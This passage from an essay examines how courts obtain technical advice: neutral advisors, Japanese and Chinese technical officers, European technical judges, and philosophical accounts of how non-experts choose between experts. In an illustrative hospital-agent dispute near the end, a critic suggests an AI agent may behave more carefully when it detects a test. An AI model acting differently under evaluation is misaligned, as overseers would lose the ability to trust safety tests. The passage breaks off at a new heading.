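The judge should choose a neutral advisor through a fair and open procedure. In a small field, the best-qualified people may already have ties to one side. The parties can usually discover an advisor's past employer, consulting job or published opinion, as the plaintiffs did with Klein, but they are less likely to discover a private view about which expert is right. Even so, they have a better chance of noticing a breach of this safeguard than of the others, if the judge names the advisor early and answers their objections.

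The judge should also define the advisor's duties, preferably in a written order, so that the advisor explains the evidence and does not decide the case. A useful order lists the technical concepts the judge finds difficult. The parties can see whether an order exists and whether it is too vague, but not whether the advisor obeys it in the judge's chambers. An affidavit of compliance gives the advisor a reason to be careful, but an advisor who oversteps without realizing it can swear one in good faith.

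An advisor should not use outside evidence, because the parties cannot challenge facts they do not know about. But such evidence is hard to distinguish from the advisor's own knowledge of the technology, which Gajarsa allowed advisors to rely on and which also comes from outside the case. An engineer who remembers a similar chip from an earlier job might be explaining a general principle or introducing a new fact. The parties have almost no way to detect a new fact unless the judge repeats it in the ruling or the advisor leaves a record, such as a bill.

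The last safeguard is a record of what the advisor taught the judge. Tashima suggested a report, a summary or a statement by the judge, and did not insist on a transcript of every conversation. He cited *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare*, in which the judge listed the questions put to the advisors and attached their reports to the ruling. An incomplete record may be harder to notice than a missing one. If the parties first see a report with the judgment, it helps them to appeal, but they cannot use it to correct a misunderstanding before the judge decides.

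In a dispute over diet products, a judge used only the first of these four safeguards. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused Enforma of advertising weight-loss products without adequate evidence. The parties selected the neutral expert, Dr. Heber. Each side then proposed scientific questions for him, but the judge adopted neither list. Heber, the judge and the parties' experts met in October 2002 without a court reporter. Later that day, the judge signed the Commission's proposed injunction and copied its findings word for word.

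Before Heber's appointment, the judge had told the parties that Heber would advise him "who's right" and that he was unlikely to disagree with Heber. He had already said that the evidence seemed to support Enforma's claim that one product trapped fat. Enforma said Heber had confirmed this claim at the meeting while the judge was out of the room. Beezer (2004), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Enforma Natural Products, Inc*, wrote that without a record the Ninth Circuit could not tell whether Heber had been an advisor or a witness. The court cancelled this injunction and a second one. Enforma won partly because the judge had been so frank about his plans. A more discreet judge could have relied on Heber just as heavily and left an appeals court much less evidence of it.

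These appeals did not discourage judges from appointing advisors. *Behind the Curtain*, a 2016 survey of the practice by Finnerty, Nickerson and Weida, described advisors as increasingly common and listed patent cases in five states, with a concentration in eastern Texas. It gave no overall count, so it is hard to say how far practice has moved from Selya's "hen's-teeth rare".

### Japan: some of the advice is public

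Some Japanese courts keep technical specialists on staff for patent cases. According to the Courts of Japan's *Technical Advisors System*, 11 full-time judicial research officials work at the Intellectual Property High Court, seven at the Tokyo District Court and three at the Osaka District Court. They include patent attorneys and former trial examiners from the Japan Patent Office, and in principle they work on every technical intellectual property case in those courts, according to a newer Courts of Japan brochure, *Use of Expert Knowledge of Technology*.

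The officials research technical questions for the judges and report back. With the presiding judge's permission, they can question the parties in court, and they can also question witnesses. WIPO's *Intellectual Property High Court*, a guide from the UN agency for intellectual property, adds that an official may "state an opinion about the case to a judge". This goes further than Selya's idea of a sounding board. The court cannot use the official's research as evidence, and the parties are not expected to question the official about it.

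Japan also has about 200 part-time technical advisors, roughly two-thirds of them university professors. Unlike the research officials, they work only on cases a court assigns them to, and the court normally has to hear the parties' views before making the assignment. They usually give their explanations with the parties present, unlike US technical advisors.

Technical advisers often speak to the judges at an explanatory session with both sides present. Each side spends at least half an hour presenting the invention and the earlier technology, sometimes with product samples or colour-coded diagrams. Three advisers attend with the judges and a research official. Everyone can then ask questions, and the advisers explain technical points. The court generally leaves their explanations out of the case file because they are not evidence. An appeals court may therefore have little to review, but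 a lawyer who hears a mistake can object immediately.

The courts counted more than 2,100 advisor appointments by April 2019 and more than 2,400 by April 2022. That suggests roughly 100 appointments a year, or a few dozen sessions a year if each session had three advisors. So the judges probably depend on the research officials alone in most technical cases.

### China: the officer signs the judgment

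China introduced technical investigation officers at the end of 2014, when it opened specialized intellectual property courts in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. The system drew on those of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, according to China Justice Observer's *Technical Examination Officers* (2020). WIPO's *Finding of technical facts* describes the later rules, which took effect in May 2019 and apply to any court that hears technical intellectual property cases, including those over patents, trade secrets and software.

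According to *Technical Investigation Officer System in China*, slides by Liu, a member of the Beijing court, patent authorities and other bodies can lend staff to the courts as full-time officers for one to two years. Other officers work part-time. All need a degree, relevant qualifications and at least five years' experience in their field. They help to collect evidence, attend hearings, write technical opinions and sit in on the judges' meetings about the case. Officers have no vote but sign the judgment.

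The parties can see from the signature who advised the judges, but not what the advice was. China Justice Observer compares the officer's opinion to an internal report by the judge's assistant, which the parties do not see. The parties can ask the court to replace an officer, but they cannot cross-examine one. If a Chinese court instead commissions a formal appraisal from an outside specialist, the result counts as evidence and the parties can bring their own experts to challenge it.

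### Shifting the burden of proof: *Sogou v. Baidu*

A dispute between two Chinese technology companies shows how much an officer's opinion can matter even without settling the case. Sogou accused Baidu of infringing its patents with software that turns keystrokes into Chinese characters. To win, Sogou had to show that Baidu's program carried out every step of a patented method. Anyone could use the program and see its functions, but the steps were in the source code, which only Baidu had. Sogou's lawyers, Lifang & Partners, write in *Sogou wins 3 out of 4 first instance software disputes against Baidu* (2018) that nobody could reconstruct that code from the installation files.

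Chinese law normally requires the patent owner to prove infringement. Mondaq's *New practice and tendency for the application of the burden of proof* explains that the statute makes an exception only for methods of manufacturing new products, a category that does not really fit typing software. But courts had begun to divide the burden of proof according to the circumstances of each case.

Managing IP's *China builds technical patent investigator system*, an article by two Chinese lawyers, describes how an officer with long experience in software development helped persuade the Beijing court's judges that Baidu's program, which had all the functions of the patented method, very probably infringed. The court then required Baidu to prove that its software worked by a different sequence of steps, which also avoided a slow outside appraisal. Sogou won three of its four cases in that court in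 April 2018. Jameson Legal's *King & Wood Mallesons secured a win for Baidu* (2018) reported that Baidu had won a related case in Shanghai in December 2017.

Two programs can perform the same functions through different steps, so inferring the steps from the functions was uncertain. How likely the programs are to share the same steps depends on how many practical ways there are to write such a program, which an experienced developer can estimate much better than a judge can. Baidu could not question the officer about the estimate, but it could use its source code to show any error. At worst, the officer's mistake would have forced Baidu to reveal confidential code in a case it should have won.

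Using a technical adviser's private advice to decide who bears the burden of proof is safer than using it to decide the case, because the party that loses on the burden can still win with better evidence. This is no longer safer if the same adviser then tells the judges in private what the code means. Courts could also use this approach in AI disputes, since the developer usually holds the evidence.

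### Advice from a former colleague

Private advice is most troubling when the adviser comes from an organization involved in the case. If the Japan Patent Office refuses a patent and its appeal board agrees, the applicant can sue the Office's commissioner in the Intellectual Property High Court. The judges may then consult a research official who used to decide such appeals for the Office. The applicant has to persuade the judges that the Office was wrong without knowing what the Office's former employee has told them.

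Loyalty is one danger, since a Chinese officer on a one-year loan may expect to return to the patent authority and may not want to criticize colleagues there. Shared habits may be a greater danger, because a former examiner who learned to judge inventions by the Office's methods could sincerely repeat its mistakes. But the same training makes examiners useful to a court, since they know both the technology and how patents are written. Evaluators whom governments place inside AI companies face a related problem if they come from the industry or hope to work in it later.

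The concern is weaker in an infringement case between two companies, because the patent office is not a party. Some concern remains, because the accused company often argues that the office should never have granted the patent. In Japan, the same panel of judges can hear both an infringement appeal and a challenge to the office's decision about the patent's validity.

Defenders of these systems point out that the officer has no vote. China Justice Observer stresses that the judge alone decides whether to accept the officer's opinion and is responsible for the result. That is an important legal limit, but Tashima's point about law clerks also applies here. A technically qualified judge does vote, but also shares responsibility for the reasons in the judgment. No figures show how often Japanese or Chinese judges disagree with their specialists.

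Recusal, the removal of someone with a conflict of interest, is a better way to deal with personal ties. It works if the parties learn the officer's name and background early enough. It can exclude an examiner who handled the disputed application, but a court that excluded everyone trained by the patent office would lose much of the expertise it wanted.

Permanent staff do save time. Judge Alsup needed about two months to appoint one economist, whereas a Japanese judge already has a research official on staff. In 2021 the Intellectual Property High Court took an average of 9.8 months to decide challenges to Patent Office decisions and 7.0 months to decide intellectual property appeals from lower courts. These averages don't show how much time the officials save, because there are no comparable cases without them.

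There is even less evidence about whether the officers make rulings more accurate. By March 2019, the Beijing court's 89 officers had worked on 1,376 cases, attended 910 hearings and written 780 opinions, according to Managing IP. The article also mentions reports that higher courts were reversing fewer patent rulings for technical errors, but it gives no numbers. Even a large fall would be hard to attribute to the officers, because China introduced them at the same time as the specialized courts. Judges in those courts might make fewer mistakes simply because they hear patent cases every week.

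## Do judges who know more technology decide more accurately?

A judge can learn about technology by hearing many patent cases, taking a short course, or training as a scientist or engineer. People who argue for "expert judges" often treat these as equivalent, but they produce different kinds of knowledge. A judge who has heard a hundred patent cases may know the law thoroughly but not understand a circuit diagram, while a chemist who becomes a judge may understand the invention but know little law. US studies suggest that experience with patent cases improves accuracy modestly at best, and the evidence on science degrees is very limited. Most of these studies rely on reversal rates, which are an imperfect measure of accuracy.

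### What a reversal rate measures

The best-known figures come from *Are District Court Judges Equipped to Resolve Patent Cases?* (Moore, 2001), which covers all 323 cases in which a party appealed a claim construction between April 1996 and the end of 2000. The Federal Circuit disagreed with the trial judge about at least one term in 33% of the cases, and about 28% of all disputed terms. It reversed the judgment or set it aside in 81% of the cases where it found a mistake. The terms that trial judges got wrong included "memory selection second switch means", but also "between" and "when", so unfamiliar technology was probably not the only difficulty.

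The 33% is strictly a rate of disagreement with the Federal Circuit. Samuel Kent, a trial judge in Texas, complained that patent cases were "ultimately resolved by people wearing propeller hats", but in 2001 only four of the Federal Circuit's twelve active judges had a technical background. Some of the questions they decided were also very close. One patent covered eyeglass frames with "greater than 3% elasticity", which could mean that a frame recovered completely after a strain of more than 3%, or that it recovered at least 3% of its original shape. The trial judge chose partial recovery and the Federal Circuit agreed, although it acknowledged that dictionaries and two of the patent's own drawings supported the other reading. If the appeals judges had given the dictionaries more weight, Moore would have counted the same ruling as an error.

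The rules of appeal also affect the rate. In the same years, the Federal Circuit reversed between 13% and 27% of all the patent cases it heard from trial courts, a lower rate than for claim construction. The court decided claim construction afresh, whereas on many other issues it had to accept the trial court's findings unless they were clearly wrong. Moore thought this difference was a likelier explanation for the gap than any special lack of skill at claim construction. Since a 2015 Supreme Court decision, the Federal Circuit has had to defer to the trial judge on factual questions that underlie a claim construction, so reversal rates from before and after that year are hard to compare.

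A third problem is that parties choose which rulings to appeal. In a review of research on these rates, Gruner notes that 88% of patent suits settle. Gruner argues that the cases reaching the Federal Circuit involve unusually uncertain claims, which different courts are likely to read differently. If Gruner is right, trial judges misread far fewer than a third of all the patents that come before them.

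Comparing two groups of judges reduces these problems, because both groups face the same appeals court and the same rules. But one group may still get harder cases, or the parties who lose before it may appeal less often, as happened in the cases with special masters.

### Experience of patent cases

In 2011 Congress set up the Patent Pilot Program, a ten-year experiment that steered patent cases in fourteen districts to judges who volunteered to hear them. More than 100 judges took part. Semet (2019), in *Specialized Trial Courts in Patent Litigation*, examined cases filed in the first five years, including several hundred in which the Federal Circuit ruled on a question of patent law. The Federal Circuit reversed pilot judges about as often as other judges, even after she controlled for differences in the legal issues, the stage of the case and the judges' experience.

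The Federal Judicial Center evaluated the program and came to a similar conclusion. According to the legal news service MLex, the Center's data showed that pilot cases were more likely to settle, went to trial 15% faster on average and led to fewer appeals, but did no better at the Federal Circuit. The program ended in 2021. Bloomberg Government's *Pilot Program's End Likely to Affect Where Patent Owners Sue* reports that the chief judge in southern Florida had decided that random assignment would serve justice best.

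The program was a good test of whether it helps to send patent cases to judges who want them, but a weaker test of whether knowledge helps. The volunteers did not need scientific training, and some of the judges they were compared with had also heard many patent cases. If pilot judges were good at settling the easier disputes, their appealed cases may also have been harder than average.

Other researchers have measured experience directly. Schwartz (2008), in *Practice Makes Perfect?*, tested whether trial judges get better at claim construction with practice, including being corrected by the Federal Circuit, and found no sign that they do. But Kesan and Ball (2011), in *Judicial Experience and the Efficiency and Accuracy of Patent Adjudication*, looked at 809 appealed rulings on a wider range of patent issues and found a benefit. They estimated that the Federal Circuit would find fault with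 at least part of a typical ruling 26% of the time if the judge had handled 11 patent cases, and 19% of the time if the judge had handled 60. Recent cases counted for more, with the estimate falling from 26% to 16% as the number of patent cases in the previous three years rose from 3 to 28.

Judges with more years on the bench did no better on appeal, so general experience did not have this effect. Experienced patent judges also finished cases about a month sooner, when the median patent case lasted nine or ten months.

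These results are encouraging but fragile. The benefit appears only after statistical adjustment for factors such as the district, the technology and the legal issue. Before adjustment, the Federal Circuit fully upheld 61% of rulings by the five most experienced judges and 62% of rulings by the hundred most experienced. Patent experience also made no difference to how often the court found a ruling completely wrong. Kesan and Ball warn that their model leaves most of the variation in reversals unexplained. And if recent practice matters, many judges get too little of it, since about 40% of those in the study had only around one patent case a year.

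Experience also affects who wins. In *Does Familiarity Breed Contempt Among Judges Deciding Patent Cases?* (2014), Lemley and colleagues found that judges with more patent experience were less likely to rule that a product infringed a patent, but no more likely to rule that a patent was invalid. The change appeared after even a few cases and was not due to a handful of unusual judges. They could not tell whether judges were losing patience with weak lawsuits, gaining confidence or learning the procedure, and they hesitated to call the change good or bad.

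Kesan and Ball found that recent experience reduced reversals more in rulings on infringement than in claim construction. Together, the two studies are consistent with experienced judges gradually coming to see infringement as the Federal Circuit does. That would make them more accurate if the Federal Circuit is usually right, but otherwise they would merely be conforming. The same doubt applies to another of Semet's results, that the Federal Circuit was in some situations less likely to reverse trial judges who had previously sat with it as temporary members. Those judges may have learned more patent law there, or just what their reviewers like.

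### A two-and-a-half-week course

Short courses are the cheapest way to teach judges about a technical subject. The best evidence on them comes from antitrust law, which protects competition between businesses and relies heavily on economists. Baye and Wright (2011), in *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, studied 714 decisions from 1996 to 2006. Some of the judges had attended a course in basic economics, typically two and a half weeks long, run by a center at George Mason University. The losing side appealed 22.7% of the decisions by judges who had taken the course and 35.5% of the rest.

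Baye and Wright counted appeals instead of reversals because appeals were more common, and because the parties had usually hired economists who could tell them whether the judge had made a mistake. Parties also appeal for other reasons, such as the amount of money at stake. Reversals show the same pattern, but trained judges' decisions led to only about 22 appeals, of which roughly three succeeded.

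The raw gap also overstates the course's effect. The sample includes 73 decisions by the Federal Trade Commission's own administrative judges, none of whom had taken the course, and parties appealed 92% of those decisions. Without them, the appeal rate for untrained judges drops to about 28%. After adjusting for this and other differences between cases, Baye and Wright estimate that training reduced the appeal rate in simple cases by about 10 percentage points, but the estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level in the versions with the most adjustments.

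The study found no benefit from the course in complex cases. This makes sense if the course taught judges how markets work but not how to find a flaw in a statistical model. However, the test for complexity was rough, because a case counted as complex if the judge's opinion used any of fourteen terms, such as "econometrics", "regression" or "expert witness", even once. Trained judges decided only two of the 78 merger cases, which were the most complex type, so the study provides little evidence on whether more training would help in the hardest disputes. Previous antitrust experience also made no significant difference.

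A short course can also promote a point of view. Critics of the George Mason program called its courses junkets and accused it of teaching judges conservative, free-market economics. An AI course for judges funded by AI developers would invite a similar complaint.

### Science degrees

Few US trial judges have a technical degree, so it is hard to tell whether having one helps. The patent law blog Written Description (2011) described a working paper by W. Michael Schuster, a practising lawyer, who searched the biographies of 617 federal trial judges and found 28 with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. He concluded that the Federal Circuit reversed these judges' claim constructions no less often than other judges'. But he had only 19 decisions by judges with such degrees. If their true reversal rate were one in three, chance could easily have produced anything from three to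 ten reversals, so only a very large advantage would have been detectable.

Barnes looked at Federal Circuit rulings on whether patents described their inventions fully enough, and found that judges with technical backgrounds were more likely than their colleagues to reverse the lower court, but not significantly more likely to strike down the patent. According to Baye and Wright, Moore found no such difference in claim construction. Appeals judges with technical backgrounds may notice errors that others miss, or may just be more willing to second-guess a trial judge. Either way, a trial judge's reversal rate may depend partly on who hears the appeal.

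### Engineers on the bench

In several European countries, technical experts sit as judges in patent cases. *Judging Patents* (Kumar, 2021) compares the German and Swiss patent courts with the plans for the Unified Patent Court, which has since opened and hears patent cases for a group of European Union countries. These technically qualified judges usually have no law degree, and the courts assign them to cases in their own field.

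| Court | Who the technical judges are | Who sits on a panel |
|---|---|---|
| German Federal Patent Court | Former patent examiners with a master's degree or equivalent and at least five years' work in their field; appointed for life | Three technical and two legal judges when someone challenges a patent's validity; three technical and one legal when the patent office has refused an application |
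| Swiss Federal Patent Court | Part-time judges, many of them patent attorneys; parliament elects them for renewable six-year terms | One technical and two legal judges |
| Unified Patent Court | Full-time or part-time judges with a technical degree and experience of patent litigation | One technical and two legal judges in the central division; three legal judges in local and regional divisions, plus a technical judge on request; two technical and three legal judges on appeal |

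A legal judge on one of these panels can ask a technical colleague a question at any point in the case, without having to find an outside expert, justify the cost and wait. Beate Schmidt, then president of the German court, argued that this guarantees a thorough examination of the technology in every case. She also pointed out that outside experts, unlike judges, bear no responsibility for the decision. The German court rarely needs outside experts.

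Switzerland adopted the system because its judges had deferred too much to experts. Until 2012, courts in 26 cantons shared about 15 to 20 patent cases a year, and many judges saw only one or two in a career. They relied on court-appointed experts. Martin Lutz, a Swiss lawyer whom Kumar quotes, wrote that judges were likely to accept "even a largely erroneous and unfounded court expert opinion". His account is much less flattering than the one US judges gave Cecil and Willging, perhaps because he was describing judges he had watched and they were describing themselves.

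Kumar concludes that technical judges make litigation faster and probably improve claim construction. The evidence is mostly the opinion of people who know the courts well, including Schmidt, who ran one of them. But Germany's reputation for quick, inexpensive patent cases rests largely on the regional courts that decide infringement, where the judges are legally trained patent specialists. The Federal Patent Court, where the technical judges sit, decides only whether patents are valid, and it has often been slower. Some patent owners won orders stopping a rival's sales and then lost the patent years later.

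Accuracy is even harder to assess. Germany does not publish how individual patent judges vote. In 2012, Switzerland both introduced technical judges and moved its patent cases to a single court, which complicates any comparison of cases before and after the reform. Kumar acknowledges that this makes it difficult to separate the effect of technical knowledge from that of legal experience. China's reforms created the same difficulty.

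### Conflicts of interest and deference

Part-time judges make it affordable for a small court to cover many technologies, but their other work creates conflicts of interest. A Swiss patent attorney may have to judge a case involving a client of their own firm or a client's competitor. The Swiss court has strict rules on this, but the country is small, and a dispute between large multinationals can rule out many of the people who understand the technology. The court's president also chooses the panel for each case, which could in theory influence the result.

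German technical judges have secure, full-time jobs, so they have less reason to worry about clients or a future employer. But they all used to work for the patent office whose decisions they review, which raises the same concern about shared habits as in Japan and China.

A technical judge might also dominate the panel. On the German validity boards, the technical judges can outvote the lawyers. In Switzerland the two legal judges have the majority, but they may find it hard to contradict the only panel member who understands the chemistry. Deliberations are secret, so outsiders can't know how often this happens. Giving the expert a vote could therefore make the old Swiss problem of deference to experts less visible without solving it.

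Swiss law has a sensible partial remedy. When a technical judge has specific expertise in the matter, the court must put that judge's expert opinion on the record and let the parties respond. The parties can then correct a mistake before the ruling, which parties in US cases with private advisors often could not do. The rule cannot show whether the other judges thought for themselves, but it gives those judges an argument from each side to consider.

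### Bringing technical judges to the United States

Kumar suggests that Congress pay for magistrate judges with technical training in courts that hear many patent cases, rather than copy the European panels. A single judge hears almost every US federal trial, and panels of three would probably cost too much. Magistrate judges are junior judges who handle pretrial matters and can conduct a whole trial if the parties agree. One in Delaware already had a doctorate in molecular biophysics. Neighbouring courts could share these judges, and patent examiners could take three years' leave to join a court's staff.

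She also points out an inconsistency in the Federal Circuit's warnings about technical advisors. The court's own judges mostly lack technical backgrounds and learn from law clerks with science degrees. The parties never find out what the clerks tell the judges, and none of the safeguards the court recommended for advisors applies to clerks. Kumar thinks judges with many patent cases could supervise technical colleagues in much the same way. That answers only part of Judge Tashima's objection, because experience with patent law does not help a judge recognize bad science.

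Recruitment may be the larger obstacle, particularly for disputes about software and AI. Kumar expects courts to struggle to hire electrical engineers and computer scientists at the salaries they can pay. Of the Swiss court's 27 technical judges, 12 had degrees in chemistry and nine in physics. A technical judge helps most in a narrow field, and a court that appoints chemists for life cannot easily retrain them as machine learning specialists.

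Supporters of generalist judges worry more about narrowness than about cost. Samuel Rifkind warned in 1951 that a patent court would develop "a jargon of its own" and policies at odds with the rest of the law. A court that hears only patent cases may also become too sympathetic to patents, because its importance depends on them and its judges spend their time with patent lawyers. Two scholars of the Unified Patent Court, Clement Petersen and Jens Schovsbo, fear that its judges could favour "technology-based values" for similar reasons. A generalist is more likely to notice when a patent dispute raises a question about competition or contracts. Kumar takes this concern seriously and has herself criticized the Federal Circuit for being too specialized. She wants Congress to try technical judges in a few courts and one field, such as biology, before going further.

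Arti Rai, another law professor, has suggested dividing the work. Technical knowledge is most useful in trial courts, which mainly find facts, while appeals courts need a broader view because they shape the law for everyone. The United States does the opposite, with generalist judges holding trials and a specialized court hearing appeals.

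## How can a non-expert tell which expert to believe?

Most courts have no technically qualified judges, so people without technical training have to choose between experts who disagree. In 1901 Learned Hand, a New York lawyer who later became one of the most admired US judges, asked how jurors could choose between two statements when each was based on a kind of experience they had never had. His answer, quoted in *Expert Evidence* (Saks, 2023), was that courts need experts precisely because jurors "are incompetent for such a task".

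Hand wrote, in a line that Hartman and Krevans quote, that the only question about experts was how courts could best use them, and he proposed that neutral experts advise the jury. Ten years later, as a judge, he had to decide a patent case about purified adrenaline without such help. *Expertise on Trial* (Dillon, 2018) begins with his complaint in that case that courts continued to "blunder along" without impartial scientific help.

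### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks whether novices can have good reasons to trust one expert over another without becoming experts themselves. He lists five kinds of evidence they might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

An imaginary dispute shows how much each one helps. A company wants to sell hospitals an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to manage prescriptions. An official has to decide whether the agent is safe enough. The company's expert says it is because it made no dangerous mistakes in 10,000 simulated tasks. A critic from a patients' group says the simulations left out the contradictions found in real medical records, and that the agent may behave more carefully when it detects a test.

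The official cannot assess whether the agent can recognize a simulation, because that is what Goldman calls an "esoteric" matter, one that only a specialist can judge. But part of the dispute is arithmetic. Even if the simulations were realistic, 10,000 tasks without a dangerous mistake would not rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, such mistakes occurring in about 3 of every 10,000 tasks. At that rate, a hospital that gave the agent 5,000 tasks a day might see one or two dangerous mistakes daily. The critic can explain this calculation, the company's expert can confirm it, and the official can conclude that the test was too small without knowing how the agent works.

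An official who can't follow the argument can still watch how the experts answer each other. Goldman thinks that an expert who rebuts every point, while the opponent rebuts none, probably knows more. If the company's expert never responds to the point about contradictory records, that counts against the company. Rebuttals are weak evidence, though, because a novice may not be able to tell a real one from one that only sounds impressive. How quickly and smoothly an expert answers is even weaker evidence, because lawyers coach their witnesses.

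Agreement from other experts seems more solid. Suppose the official starts out thinking the agent is as likely to be safe as not, and that any competent engineer would call a safe agent safe 80% of the time and an unsafe one safe 20% of the time. One favourable opinion raises the probability that the agent is safe from 50% to 80%. A second opinion, reached independently, raises it to about 94%. But if the second engineer simply trusts the first, the probability stays at 80%. Goldman shows that a second opinion multiplies the odds by this ratio:

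*P*(second expert agrees with the first, if the agent is safe) ÷ *P*(second expert agrees with the first, if the agent is unsafe)

A second expert's agreement adds nothing if that expert is just as likely to go along with a wrong opinion as with a right one. The same is true of a tenth or hundredth expert like this. So the official should ask how the other engineers reached their views. An engineer who ran separate tests, or who searched the company's tests for flaws and found none, adds a lot, while ten people who only read the company's summary add very little.

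The official also has to decide whose agreement matters. Saks describes how US courts decided whether the relevant field accepted "voiceprints", a technique for identifying a speaker from a recording. Judges who consulted only voiceprint examiners always admitted the evidence, while those who also wanted to hear from acoustical engineers, linguists and statisticians always excluded it. An official who asks only people who build AI agents may likewise get a different answer than one who also asks statisticians and hospital pharmacists.

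Credentials are a form of agreement too, because a university or professional body awards them to people who have learned what its members consider important. They help the official exclude someone with no relevant training, but in a serious dispute both experts usually have good ones. Their value also depends on whether the field's methods work. Saks writes that for decades arson investigators relied on nearly two dozen supposed signs of arson that later proved useless for telling deliberate fires from accidental ones. Seniority would not have made an investigator more reliable, because it only meant more practice with the same signs.

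### When every expert has ties to the industry

An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have funded studies of their more promising drugs, which could explain some of the gap. Saks describes an experiment that rules out this kind of explanation. Researchers paid 108 forensic experts to review the same case files and told each of them, at random, that one side or the other had hired them. The experts' opinions leaned towards that side, although nobody had asked them to favour it.

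In the hospital case, the company's expert has an obvious interest in approval. The critic may also have something to gain, such as a reputation for finding dangers. The official can use these interests to help decide whom to believe if one expert clearly has less at stake, but not if both depend on the AI industry for salaries, research funds or access to models.

Industry ties across a whole field also weaken the other evidence. The engineers who agree with the company's expert, and the professors who trained them, may have the same ties. Goldman considers a discipline-wide bias more serious than one expert's fee because a novice is less likely to notice it. Saks adds that if one side has much better access to a type of expert, the jury may hear no disagreement and think there is nothing to disagree about.

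The official can still consider which opinion an expert's bias would favor. If an engineer employed by the industry says the agent is unsafe, the engineer's salary is unlikely to explain that opinion. A reassuring opinion from the same engineer deserves less weight.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Only an astronomer can work out that an eclipse will occur over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether the astronomer was right. The official could likewise ask both experts to predict, in writing, how many mistakes the agent will make on a new set of untidy records. After someone else has run the test, the official only needs to count the mistakes, and the experts' ties to industry no longer matter much.

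Judging experts by their predictions works better for frequent mistakes than for rare disasters, which may not occur in any affordable test. A track record may also be a poor guide when the technology changes. Someone who wrongly predicted disaster for five earlier agents could be right about a more capable sixth. Jurors also cannot research a witness's record themselves, but an agency that hears from the same experts year after year could keep a record of their predictions.

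Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". If he is right, an overseer needs fairly little engineering knowledge, but needs to know a lot about how each expert reached their opinion, who paid for it and what would prove it wrong.

### Brewer's argument that the choice is arbitrary

A more pessimistic view comes from Brewer, in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998). He imagines two groups of mathematicians who disagree about whether Andrew Wiles really proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and a panel of twelve non-mathematicians who listen to both and decide. Nobody would trust the panel's answer, yet Brewer thinks that US trials are disturbingly similar. His argument goes roughly like this:

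1. A court needs good reasons for its findings of fact. It may not toss a coin to decide whether a traffic light was red, even if the coin happens to give the right answer.
2. To have good reasons for believing one scientific expert over another, a person must understand the aims and methods of science.
3. Most judges and jurors lack that understanding, so they rely on credentials, reputation and demeanour.
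4. These signs do not reveal which of two sincere and similarly qualified experts is right.
5. The choice between the experts is therefore arbitrary, and a verdict that depends on it is not legally justified.

Brewer calls the principle behind this argument "intellectual due process". It implies that an overseer who has to settle a scientific dispute needs real scientific training, though not necessarily a career in the field. He wants the same person to have both legal authority and scientific competence. Dillon objects that nobody can be an expert in every science that comes to court. He proposes an office of scientists inside the federal courts, who would decide scientific questions before trial and testify at trial.

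The argument's least convincing claim is that a non-expert has nothing useful to go on. Demeanour may be worthless, but independent tests and successful predictions can guide a non-expert better than chance even if they are imperfect. Courts also have a non-arbitrary rule for real ties: they rule against the party that has the burden of proof. If the law required the company to prove that its hospital agent was safe, an official who could not tell which expert was right would have a good reason to refuse approval. But a critic can nearly always raise another doubt, so the official would still have to judge which doubts are serious.

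### Hardwig's case for relying on experts

Brewer's second step sets a standard that most ordinary beliefs would fail. Hardwig made this point more than a decade earlier in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct, but he had not done the research and could not follow the mathematics of relativity. He argued that such beliefs can still be rational. If a layperson has good reasons to think an expert has good reasons for a claim, the layperson has good reasons to believe it too. The expert may also be relying on other people, as long as someone in the chain has the actual evidence.

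Hardwig argued that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. A person who insisted on checking everything would have cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who trusted the right people. Scientists also depend on each other this way, so a rule against believing what one can't personally verify would exclude much of science.

This is a good reason to think an official can rely on an expert's report about the hospital agent without understanding the agent, but it helps less when two reports conflict. Hardwig acknowledged in a footnote that a patient whose doctors disagree faces an "often excruciating practical problem", and insisted only that the patient should not read up on the illness and make their own diagnosis. By this account, an overseer needs to know how to identify the experts, but hardly anything about the subject itself. Judges can't fully follow Hardwig, because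 the law makes them responsible for the decision.

### Educating the decision-maker or deferring to the expert

In a 1993 article, law professors Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller framed this disagreement as a practical choice for courts. An expert can educate the jurors, explaining the evidence and the reasoning until they can judge the conclusion for themselves, or the jurors can defer, accepting the conclusion because an expert reached it. Allen and Miller preferred education because a trial is supposed to end in the jury's own judgment.

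Allen responded in *Expertise and the Daubert Decision* to the obvious objection that teaching jurors takes too long. He accepted that some cases might require months of instruction, but thought very few subjects would be impossible to teach. Courts already spend months teaching jurors about complicated disputes that involve no science, he pointed out, and never suggest that jurors should simply defer to an outsider. He saw no good reason to treat science differently.

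When deciding which experts a jury may hear, US courts have tried both deferring to the expert's field and evaluating the expert's method directly. Under *Frye v. United States* (1923), judges asked whether the relevant field generally accepted a technique. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to examine the method themselves. They can ask, for example, whether anyone has tested it, how often it gives wrong answers and whether other scientists have reviewed it. Dillon concludes from surveys and studies of rulings that judges often apply these criteria unreliably or not at all.

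Cheng (2022), in *The Consensus Rule*, would therefore scrap the *Daubert* approach, because it requires lay people to make decisions only experts can make. He would have courts rely on the consensus of the expert community instead. This would work well for a question that specialists have studied for years, but badly for the hospital agent, because specialists may have had only weeks to study the new model and may not have reached a consensus.

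Partial education can make non-experts overconfident. *Epistemic Exceptionalism* (2019) argues that judges overestimate their ability to understand technical evidence, and that this is one reason they fail to appoint neutral experts. Hardwig's patient who reads up on an illness could make the same mistake.

An overseer can use different approaches for different questions in the same case. The official in the hospital dispute could learn enough statistics, in what might be an hour, to see that the test was too small. Whether agents behave differently when they detect a test is a much harder question, so the official would do better to rely on specialists who have studied it and do not work for the company.

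### Bazelon and Leventhal on leaded gasoline

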